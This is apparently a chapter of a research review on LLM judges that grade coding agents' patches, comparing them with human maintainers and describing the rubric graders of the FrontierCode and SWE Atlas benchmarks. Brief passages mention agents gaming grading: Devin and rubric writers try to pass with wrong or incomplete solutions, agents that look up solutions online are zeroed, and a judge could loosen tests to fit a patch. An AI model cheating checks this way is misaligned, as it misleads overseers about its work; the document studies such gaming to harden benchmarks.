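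For code, a syntax check takes almost no computation and can catch a collapse in quality that a judge misses. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examines two trained versions of a coding model, one rewarded by tests and the other by a strong AI judge. When the researchers generated new answers with the released models, both versions produced many programs that couldn't run because of invalid syntax, yet their judge-based scores stayed high. Because the version trained on tests had the same problem, the study doesn't show that training on a judge's score caused it.

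## Comparisons with human graders

Many of the error rates in earlier sections were calculated as if human verdicts were correct. But people make mistakes when they grade patches, and they often disagree with one another. A judge that agrees with people on 80% of patches may be poor or excellent, depending on how often two people would agree on the same patches.

### Maintainers reviewing merged code

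For its March 2026 study, the research nonprofit METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

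The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. They rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a change they could merge, so at least half of the rejected ones needed little more work. Some rejections may have been reasonable, since a project's standards can rise over time. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request.

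METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the scores from SWE-bench's tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. For both figures, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue.

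The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the example model's corrected score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected score would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

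Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Maintainers found more functional failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing patches than in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A judge could catch many of the quality problems only if the rubric included the project's conventions.

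The gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there could come from worse patches or a stricter reviewer.

The study also has limits that affect its main result. It covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise a rejected patch. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept. Some maintainers may have recognized the human patches or guessed which code came from a model.

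### How often reviewers agree

METR's study can't show how often two maintainers would have agreed, because each reviewed different patches. Le, Bao and colleagues measured agreement between developers in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018). They asked 35 professional developers to compare 189 patches by early repair tools with the reference patches and say whether each pair behaved the same. Five developers graded each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4%, and the average kappa between two developers was 0.69.

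The tools' creators had already labeled the same patches, and their labels matched the developers' majority verdict 89% of the time. The two groups gave opposite verdicts in 12 cases, and in 10 of these the creators had called the patch correct. The sample is small, but this result is a reason not to let people grade their own systems' output.

Disagreement is also common in ordinary code review. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions in the study received both positive and negative scores. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project still merged the patch 71% of the time, often after the author had revised it, so an early negative review is a poor label for the final patch.

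People agree more when the question is narrow. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), two people judged whether one pull request directly fixed an earlier one, and they agreed on 45 of 50 pairs (a kappa of 0.77). Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the same question for thousands of pairs. One of the researchers relabeled a new sample and agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.78 on agents' pull requests.

Agreement was weaker in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which asked a less clear-cut question. Three experts read 60 comments by an AI code reviewer and decided whether each described a known bug, made another valid point or was useless. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' majority on 71.7%. That would be a poor result for the pull-request question, but here it is near the top of the range between experts. However, a majority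 is usually easier to match than an individual.

### Google's shared rubrics

Much of this disagreement may come from people applying different standards. Shi and colleagues tested this before building the judge described in the first section. Three of the researchers graded 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch had made a failing test pass. Each researcher read the bug reports and reference patches, wrote their own rubrics and marked every patch valid or invalid. They then graded the same patches again with a colleague's rubrics.

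| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three people, each using their own rubrics | 0.31 |
| One person, using their own rubrics and then a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two people using the same rubrics | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new people using refined rubrics | 0.66 |

The figures for three people are Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. When the researchers used their own rubrics, they disagreed about what caused a bug, whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and which requirements mattered besides correct behavior. They also sometimes misunderstood the code. When the rubric changed, people disagreed with their own earlier verdicts almost as much as they disagreed with one another.

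These results come from only five bugs. A shared rubric can also lead graders to make the same mistake, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate.

#### Drafting and refining the rubrics

The researchers then built a process for producing shared rubrics with less human work. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from a bug report and the reference patch, following a template that called for the bug's root cause, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer corrected the draft and explained each edit, and another checked the edits. Gemini then applied the finished rubric to each diff. The developers had to refine each rubric only once, no matter how many patches the judge would grade with it.

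Tools called sanitizers found the bugs by watching running programs for faults such as reading memory before anything had been stored there. The developers edited 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit amounted to 14% of the draft's length, and the largest to 70%.

The developers deleted text from 39 rubrics, reworded text in 14 and added text to only 3. In 31 rubrics, they removed needless constraints, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10, they loosened requirements that only a patch resembling the reference could meet, and in 9 they corrected factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. The small number of additions may mean that the draft rubrics were nearly complete, or that the developers overlooked missing requirements, which are harder to notice than wrong ones.

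#### Results on 115 patches

The main test used the 115 patches from the first section, which covered 48 bugs. Three researchers on the project graded each patch using the refined rubrics, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Before any discussion, all three agreed on 81 patches and disagreed on the other 34.

The published figures are detailed enough to rebuild the judge's results for each group. Of the 81 unanimous patches, people had marked 35 valid. The judge's recall of 0.94 means that it accepted 33 of these, and its precision of 0.80 means that it accepted 41 patches in all, so 8 were invalid. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the results for the disputed patches:

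| Patches | Valid, accepted | Valid, rejected | Invalid, accepted | Invalid, rejected | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 115 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 49 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 81 unanimous | 33 | 2 | 8 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 34 disputed | 8 | 1 | 14 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The first row repeats the counts from the first section. On the unanimous patches, the judge and the human graders agreed 88% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

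The judge accepted 17% of the invalid patches that human graders unanimously rejected, but 56% of the invalid patches they disagreed on. The human labels are least certain for the disputed patches, so some of the 14 acceptances counted as errors there may be correct.

People and the judge disagreed for similar reasons:

| Cause | Patches on which people disagreed | Patches on which the judge and the consensus disagreed |
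|---|---|---|
| Someone overlooked a requirement | 15 | 10 |
| Unnecessary changes | 9 | 9 |
| Ambiguous rubric | 8 | 6 |
| Dispute about whether the code was correct | 2 | 0 |

The last column counts the judge as one of the graders. Most disagreements between human graders came from a missed requirement or from a rule the rubric didn't state clearly. Hardly any were about how the code behaved.

The judge was lenient, so it underestimated the share of invalid patches, rejecting 45% of the sample while people considered 62% invalid. The researchers also ran it on all 504 patches that had passed the tests for these bugs, and it rejected 43.5%. If its error rates were the same on this full set, the true share of invalid patches was about 59%.

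#### Other rubrics

The researchers repeated the test with three cheaper alternatives to a refined rubric. The error counts below are again rebuilt from the published precision and recall:

| What the judge used | Kappa | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rubric | 0.57 | 22 | 3 |
| Unrefined draft | 0.38 | 19 | 15 |
| Reference patch, no rubric | 0.39 | 29 | 7 |
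| Free-form rubric, no template or refinement | 0.29 | 35 | 8 |

Refining the rubrics prevented 12 wrong rejections, probably because the developers had removed requirements that only the reference patch met. But the judge accepted three more invalid patches with the refined rubrics than with the drafts, although Shi and colleagues credit the edits with removing errors that had led it to accept invalid patches. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.65 only because the judge accepted more valid patches.

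Whether refining the rubrics is worth the effort therefore depends on whether people review the patches the judge accepts. In this sample, at the example costs in the section on abstention, the draft and refined rubrics both cost 455 if nobody reviews the verdicts. If people review every accepted patch, the drafts cost 171 and the refined rubrics 141.

Shared rubrics may explain some of the judge's high agreement with the human graders, since a mistaken requirement could lead both to the same wrong verdict and raise the kappa. The human graders were members of the research team and hadn't written the code that the patches changed. All the bugs came from one company's tools, and the study tested one judge model.

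### Agents and engineers reviewing the same tasks

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared people with agents on a related problem, deciding whether a benchmark task is broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the repository, run tests and study failed attempts. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the same tasks.

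| | Supervised agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The percentages are shares of all 731 tasks. The faults the engineers chose overlapped with those the agents chose in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task.

The largest difference was over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. These may be harder to spot than overly strict tests, which visibly fail good solutions, because a reviewer has to think of something the test should have checked.

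OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks both groups judged broken. Since both reviewed the same 286 tasks, the number must be between 163 and 200. Raw agreement could therefore range from 57% to 83%, and kappa from −0.22 to 0.51. Similar totals are weak evidence that two graders agree about individual cases. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both could have missed the same faults.

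The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes another audit, which covered the whole benchmark and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The audit counted tasks as unsolvable if they were ambiguous or had tests that were too narrow. Tests that check too little don't make a task unsolvable, which could explain part of the difference from OpenAI's figures.

### When people see the judge's verdict first

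OpenAI's engineers formed an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before reading the agents' analysis. People who see a suggested verdict first may accept it even if they wouldn't have reached it themselves.

Such an effect could have contributed to the very high agreement that Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, graded agents' work on 43 large programming tasks from Alibaba. For each of 750 rubric items, it cited evidence and decided whether the patch had met the requirement fully, partly or not at all. Three technical annotators then saw each verdict with its cited evidence and decided whether it was justified. The judge agreed with their consensus on 95.2% of the items.

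Showing people a judge's reasons can raise their agreement with it even if the judge hasn't improved. If people working alone would disagree with 10% of its verdicts, but would accept half of those after reading its reasons, agreement would rise from 90% to 95%. The cited evidence may also have helped the annotators find the right answer, and the study can't separate these effects.

The same concern applies to the comparison with simpler judges. Agreement fell to 70.3% without the detailed acceptance criteria, and to 78.0% for an agent that had the criteria but searched the repository by itself. These drops are large enough that the criteria and the system's way of gathering evidence probably helped. But if the annotators started from the full system's verdicts, their labels would have favored that system over the others.

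*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a way to make this influence visible. Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, first label each piece of a patch as necessary or unnecessary. They agreed on 72 of 80 pieces, a kappa of 0.63. The researchers plan to approve or override each label, give a reason for every override, and publish the judges' labels, the final labels and the override rate separately.

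A low override rate could mean that the judge is accurate or that people aren't reading carefully. To tell which, a team could hide the judge's verdict from human graders on a random sample of patches. If people disagree with the judge on 10% of the hidden verdicts but override only 3% of the visible ones, the visible verdicts are probably influencing them.

### Is agreement with people a good target?

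One objection to all these comparisons is that agreement with human reviewers means little when the reviewers disagree among themselves. A judge could match one reviewer but not another who is equally competent. How serious this is depends on why the reviewers disagree.

Some disagreements between graders are mistakes. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority about a patch to look at it again, without mentioning the disagreement. Of the eight who replied, five changed their verdict to match the majority. In Google's study, the most common cause of disagreement was that someone had overlooked a requirement. A consensus reached after discussion is a better target in such cases than one person's first answer.

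Other disputes arise because nobody has decided what the rule is. Unnecessary changes and ambiguous rubrics caused 17 of the 34 disputes in Google's study. Shi and colleagues propose treating any patch with unnecessary changes as invalid. A team might prefer a more lenient rule, but either rule would give human graders and the judge the same standard.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing graders to choose one verdict can hide that they consider more than one reasonable. Suppose ten people all think a patch could reasonably pass or fail, but each must choose one, and seven choose "pass". An LLM judge that fails the patch disagrees with the majority, even though all ten consider that verdict reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The model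 that looked best by the usual measures performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers.

One proposal is to ask graders to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option. For patches, this would separate items that people find hard from items that have no single right answer. It is unclear how much difference this would make for code, since many questions about a program's behavior have a definite answer.

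A reviewer may also reject a patch for reasons outside the code. Hirao and colleagues found that projects sometimes abandoned disputed patches because of release plans or because someone else was solving the same problem. A judge that reads only the task and the diff can't predict such rejections, so disagreeing with the reviewer about them doesn't count against the judge. Wu and colleagues also point out that outside reviewers, even when unanimous, have no direct access to the maintainers' intentions.

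The objection therefore limits what an agreement score can show, though agreement is still useful. If two people each grade 95% of yes/no items correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of items. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 95%. A higher score against either person would be partly luck, or would suggest that the judge shares that person's mistakes.

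*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) gives an example of such a ceiling. Three models labeled commits (saved changes to a codebase), and two people labeled 100 of them. The models' kappa was between 0.63 and 0.65 with one person and between 0.70 and 0.75 with the other. The paper concludes that a higher kappa with the first person might only mean that a model had copied that person's errors. Despite this good agreement, only the human labels showed a statistically significant difference between human-supervised code and code by people alone.

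It is fairer to ask whether the judge could replace one of the human graders. Pereira and colleagues used the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people. The test also gives the model an allowance because human labels are slower and more expensive. With an allowance of 0.2 or less, the model beat none of the three experts. At 0.3 it beat two, and at 0.5 it beat all three. Whether the model could replace an expert on this task therefore depended on how much the team valued the savings in time and money.

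### Where human time helps most

Few published studies report how long human grading takes. METR recorded the length of each review but didn't report it, and Shi and colleagues left a study of time savings for later. Le and colleagues asked each developer to grade 27 patches in up to an hour, so a verdict took at most a little over two minutes on average, and the five verdicts on each patch took at most about 11 minutes of developer time. These developers had the reference patch beside the one they were grading, so reviewing new work probably takes longer.

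At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a person's two-minute verdict costs $2 and a ten-minute review costs $10. The most expensive reviewer in the Claude 5.5 experiment cost $0.12 per patch. A judge can also work through hundreds of patches without waiting for a person to be free. No published study appears to have timed people and a judge on the same patches, so the actual saving is unknown.

A judge also applies the same written standard to every patch, but only as long as the team keeps the same model. Pereira and colleagues had different judges rate the same comments, all written by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of them useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 36.6% useful. People have the advantage of knowing things nobody has written down, such as why a project avoids a certain design. A person also has to take responsibility for merging a change, explain the decision and arrange a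 repair if it goes wrong. A judge can't take on that role, though its citations can help the person who does.

Given these differences, people's time is probably most useful in three places. The first is the rubric, since one correction affects every later verdict. Suppose refining a rubric takes 20 minutes and reviewing a patch takes 10. If the judge rejects 45% of patches, as it did in Google's sample, and people review only the rest, they save an average of 4.5 minutes per patch. By the fifth patch, the total time saved exceeds the 20 minutes spent on the rubric. Google's sample had at most three patches per bug, too few to recover that time, but a benchmark that tests many agents on the same tasks would recover it quickly.

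People should also grade the patches that reviewers are likely to disagree about. A team can't know in advance which ones those are, but disagreement between models is a useful hint. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the three models disagreed about roughly one commit in six, and their majority vote was right on only about half of those. Sending such patches to a person fits the escalation rule described earlier, and two people should grade them if a mistake would be serious.

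The remaining time can go to spot checks, and Google's results suggest checking more acceptances than rejections. About one in three of that judge's acceptances was wrong, compared with one in 17 of its rejections. At ten minutes per review, a reviewer would find about two mistakes in an hour of checking acceptances, but an hour of checking rejections would turn up a mistake only about a third of the time. The sample still needs a few rejections, because otherwise nobody would notice if the judge began to reject a valid kind of solution that the rubric's author hadn't foreseen.

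## Rubric judges in working benchmarks

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, combines most of the methods described so far. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The repositories' maintainers wrote the tasks and rubrics, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They tried to write rubrics that only patches they would be willing to merge could satisfy.

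### Dividing the work between programs and models

Each rubric item has a grading method:

| What the item covers | How FrontierCode checks it | When the patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behavior | Runs the benchmark's tests on the patched code | All the tests pass |
| Build, style checks and existing behavior | Runs a shell command | The command reports success |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code | They fail |
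| Correct behavior on tasks with many possible solutions | A model adapts the tests or the program so that they fit together, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope | A program checks which files changed and by how much; a model may also check where in a file the changes are | The changes stay within set limits |
| Code quality | A model reads the diff against a written prompt | The model's score reaches a threshold |

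The first three methods need no judge. Running the agent's tests on the original code is the check that item 3 of the `fetch()` rubric required. This check is unreliable when the task adds a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the original code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test checks nothing useful.

The fourth method handles tests that require a specific function name, such as `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified, by letting a model rename the function in the test before it runs. The result then depends on the model's edits, and a wrong patch could pass if the model loosened a comparison to fit the patch. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

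These benchmarks use tests wherever a program can settle the question and leave readability, idiomatic code and architecture to a model. A test normally gives the same patch the same result every time, and how careful the code looks doesn't affect that result. Tests are also easier to fix. If a test accepts a wrong patch, the author can see the problem from that one patch and strengthen the test. When a model scores code quality, two working patches can deserve different scores, so the author has to compare several patches and check that the better ones score higher. Tests need auditing too, because one that is too strict will reject the same valid solution every time.

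### What a mistake on a blocker costs

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of all the items it passes. Blockers can cover matters other than correctness, such as performance or scope.

Suppose a rubric's weights add up to 20, and the score is the weight passed divided by that total. A patch that passes every blocker but fails other items worth 4 points scores 80%. If the judge wrongly fails it on one more item worth 1 point, the score drops to 75%, or to zero if that item is a blocker.

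Cognition averages the results of five attempts by each model, which evens out luck in the attempts but not the judge's bias.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later revision in which a run also scores zero if the agent consulted an internet source that contained the solution. The diff doesn't show this, so checking for it requires a record of the agent's session.

### Two patches with the same output

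One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must add a `LOG_WARNING()` function that puts "warning:" before a message and always sends it to standard error. The agent must then use this function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings are several lines long. These simplified examples show two ways to print them:

```cpp
// Version A
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
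              << "Second line\n";

// Version B
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place, and a test of the output can't distinguish them. But one of the blockers requires version A, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote version B. Lu and colleagues object that version B works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` write to the same place. If a developer later redirected `LOG_WARNING()` to a log file, the file would contain only the first line of each message, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

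To justify failing version B, a judge would have to cite both the call to `LOG_WARNING()` and the `std::cerr` line that continues its message, because either line could be fine by itself. But if the old program already printed each line of the message through `std::cerr`, the agent may have changed only the first and left the others as unchanged context. An automatic rule that accepts only added lines as evidence would then discard a correct verdict.

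The judge needs more evidence to pass a patch than to fail it, because a single split warning is enough for a failure, while a pass means that no warning anywhere in the codebase is split. To support a pass, the judge would have to cite every multi-line warning or record a search for `std::cerr` lines that continue an earlier warning.

These citations would prove that the patch mixes the two ways of printing, but not that this should block a merge. That decision comes from the rubric, and critics can reasonably call it a matter of taste, because the program works, the problem is hypothetical, and another maintainer might merge the patch and suggest a cleanup later. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that having maintainers and Cognition's researchers define good code makes the judgment more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective.

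One argument for the blocker is that the task asks for the new function to handle every warning, and the later lines are part of a warning. Another is that the benchmark tries to predict whether a particular project's maintainers would merge a patch, which depends partly on their preferences. The size of the penalty is harder to defend. If this item were an ordinary one worth 1 point out of 20, a patch that met everything else would score 95% instead of zero. Scores with and without the style blockers would show how much such choices affect the results, but Lu and colleagues don't report them.

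Another option is to leave taste out. A bug-finding evaluation described on the AI Engineer conference's website counts only defects with a concrete consequence, such as a crash or lost data, and excludes style and design preferences. Both versions would pass under that rule, which would also exclude many of the quality problems that led METR's maintainers to reject working patches.

### Trying to break a rubric before using it

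FrontierCode's rubric writers first record their reason for each rubric item. They then try to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer would. In the warning task, this might mean converting only the warnings that the tests trigger. If the solution passes, the rubric is too weak. Devin, a coding agent, also looks for ways to cheat.

The author next writes a valid solution that differs from the reference patch and checks that it passes. For the warning task, an agent could build the whole message as one string and pass it to `LOG_WARNING()` once. This would avoid the problem with version B, but a judge that requires version A's exact layout might reject it.

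Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%. Failing a blocker means a score of zero, so the solutions in the middle must pass all the blockers and lose points only on other items. If a clearly better solution doesn't get a higher score, the author has to change the items or their weights. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher then check the task, and researchers solve a random sample of tasks themselves.

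This is more thorough than only checking that the reference patch passes, but it can't establish how often the grading is wrong. If errors are independent, a rubric and judge that misgrade 20% of patches would still grade all four solutions correctly 41% of the time. The same person writes the rubric and the solutions, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both. The author also revises the rubric until these solutions get suitable scores, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurately new patches will be graded. To measure the error rate, a maintainer who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts would need to grade new patches.

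### The claimed 81% reduction in errors

Lu and colleagues describe their main evidence for better grading in two ways. They first report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it accepts fewer wrong solutions. Later, they report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, where misclassifications also include false negatives, or correct solutions that the benchmark rejects.

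The two claims can imply very different numbers of remaining errors. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects another 20. An 81% cut in wrong acceptances alone would leave about 24 of the 40 errors, while an 81% cut in all errors would leave about 8.

The figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but the announcement doesn't state how many there were or who decided which were correct. If the researchers used FrontierCode's own standards to decide, the comparison would favor FrontierCode. The baseline is also weak. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark that relies entirely on tests, and OpenAI's audit found many of its tasks broken. The 81% describes FrontierCode's whole grading system, so it doesn't show how often the model that reads the diffs is wrong.

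Cognition has no plans to release the tasks, because it wants to keep them out of models' training data. So outsiders can't read the rubrics or regrade the patches, apart from the example in the announcement. The announcement also doesn't name the judge model or give the thresholds for its scores.

### Version 2.0

In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version also includes more repositories and new kinds of work, such as security fixes.

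More blockers make it harder for a bad patch to pass, but each one is another chance to reject a good patch by mistake.

False alarms of this kind would lower every score by the same proportion if they affected all coding agents equally. Between the versions, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 17%, from 54.6% to 45.5%, but Kimi K3's fell by 60%, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Most of Kimi K3's drop must therefore have another cause, such as harder tasks, unless the grading is much harsher on its patches.

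Some of the new criteria are about thoroughness and cover unstated requirements that an agent should be able to work out from the task and the code. For example, the task may describe a bug in one part of the program but not mention that a related part has the same bug, and a thorough agent would fix both. In the `fetch()` task, the item about other callers of `session.get()` would be such a requirement.

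Such items could help with the problem in the Claude 5.5 experiment, where reviewers described a defect and then accepted the patch. The rubric's author has already decided that the defect matters, so the judge only has to check for it. If the item names the related function, it also shows the judge where to look. But the diff alone may still mislead the judge, since an agent could fix both parts by changing code they share.

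However, these items make fairness harder to judge. An agent can't satisfy every expectation a maintainer might have, so the rubric's author needs to show that the task or the existing code implies the requirement. One safeguard would be to record that evidence in the rubric, with its own file and line numbers, before anyone grades a patch.

In 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one task, an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project after a person confirmed it. Correcting reference solutions should reduce one kind of false alarm described earlier, in which a reviewer rejected a patch for a real defect that the reference patch also contained. It may also make a memorized fix less useful to a coding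 agent. But it complicates the idea of a "mergeable" patch, since maintainers had already merged code that might fail the new rubric.

Scores are still far from the maximum. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, ahead of the three other models in its table. Some of the remaining failures may not be the agents' fault, however. The reference solutions show that at least one patch can score well on each task, but they don't show that an equally good patch with a different design would also score well.

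### SWE Atlas

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mix of programs and rubrics, and its developers have published much more about the judge. The benchmark has 284 tasks: 124 questions about a codebase, 90 requests for new tests and 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganizes code without changing what it does. Experts wrote the rubrics, unlike the agent-written ones in the study discussed earlier, which Raghavendra also led.

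For refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, a program runs the project's tests and checks that the agent hasn't changed any test files. A judge then reads the diff and decides whether the agent removed old code, avoided harmful changes and achieved the purpose of the refactoring. All rubric items on these points are blockers. The judge also grades documentation updates, but those grades don't affect the result. The benchmark has no weighted score, so a patch either passes or fails.

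Between 60% and 80% of the refactoring attempts would pass if only the tests counted, but the share that satisfies the rubric is roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Tests can't detect a leftover copy of a function if the program still works. Some of the gap may come from the judge's mistakes.

When an agent writes tests, a program runs them twice, first on the working code and then with the function they are supposed to test replaced by an empty stand-in. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. This check would also expose many tests that fail on old code only because a function is missing. In one task, the stand-in always returned 0, and GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case where 0 was the right answer. The test passed both times, so the program rejected it without a judge.

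The experts' reference solution must pass all the checks, and three other experts review each rubric. The researchers remove any item that at least two reviewers consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Cognition also deliberately tries to pass with a bad solution, but these researchers don't describe any such attempts.

#### The judge's instructions

The refactoring judge, Claude Opus 4.5, receives the task, the diff and one rubric item. It must answer yes or no and explain why. It doesn't have to cite a file or line, and it can't abstain. It must also treat anything after "such as" or "for example" as an illustration, not a requirement. A patch can therefore pass with a solution the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as putting shared code somewhere other than the location the item suggests.

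The instructions for negative items are riskier. One example item reads "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code in the refactored module." The judge is supposed to answer "yes" if the patch does introduce unsafe code, and a program turns that "yes" into a failure. A judge that read the item literally would answer "yes" for a clean patch, causing it to fail.

Requiring a citation would help here, because the judge would have no line of unsafe code to cite. Writing "Introduces unsafe code" and keeping the same meaning for "yes" would be even simpler.

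#### How accurate is the judge?

Raghavendra and colleagues compared three LLM judges' verdicts with people's on 200 rubric verdicts from all three categories. Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with people (kappa 0.88), followed by GPT-5 (0.84) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.78). Choosing the best judge on the same 200 verdicts probably inflates its kappa slightly.

In a second test, Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers to codebase questions five times, and all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of the rubric items. This shows that its grading is consistent, at least on written answers, but doesn't show whether the grades are correct.

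A kappa of 0.88 per item can still leave many patches with the wrong result. If people and the judge each marked half of the 200 items as met, that kappa would mean about 12 disagreements, or 6%. A judge that wrongly failed 6% of met items would pass a perfect patch only 40% of the time on a rubric with 15 blockers, if its errors were independent. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of the refactoring tasks, so the judge's errors must be less frequent than that or tend to occur on the same patches. Some of the disagreements may also be human mistakes. Comparing final pass or fail results with human decisions would show how often patches get the wrong result, but the researchers report agreement only on single items. They also don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections or report the agreement between people.

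One recommendation is to fix the version of the judge model and compare scores only if the same judge produced them. For codebase questions, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* supplements the judge with a program that fails any attempt that changes the code.

### What the benchmarks publish about their judges

Cognition refers readers of the 2.0 announcement to the original one for its grading methods, so the first column of this table relies on that:

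| | FrontierCode | SWE Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Not named | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Verdict on a judged item | Score compared with a threshold | Yes or no |
| Must the judge cite lines? | No information | No, only an explanation |
| May the judge abstain? | No information | No |
| Judge's error | No figure for the judge alone | Kappa of 0.88 with people on 200 verdicts |
| Tasks and judge prompts | Private, apart from an example | Public |

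Cognition could publish the judge's error rates and still keep its tasks private. Maintainers could grade a few hundred items without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Cognition could then report the false success and false alarm rates separately for blockers and for other items.

Making the tasks public lets outsiders test the judge, but developers may also train models to satisfy the rubrics, a risk Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher could grade the same SWE Atlas refactoring patches twice, once with the current prompt and once with a prompt that requires cited lines and allows abstention. Comparing both sets of verdicts with human labels would provide the missing test of whether citations make verdicts on diffs more accurate.
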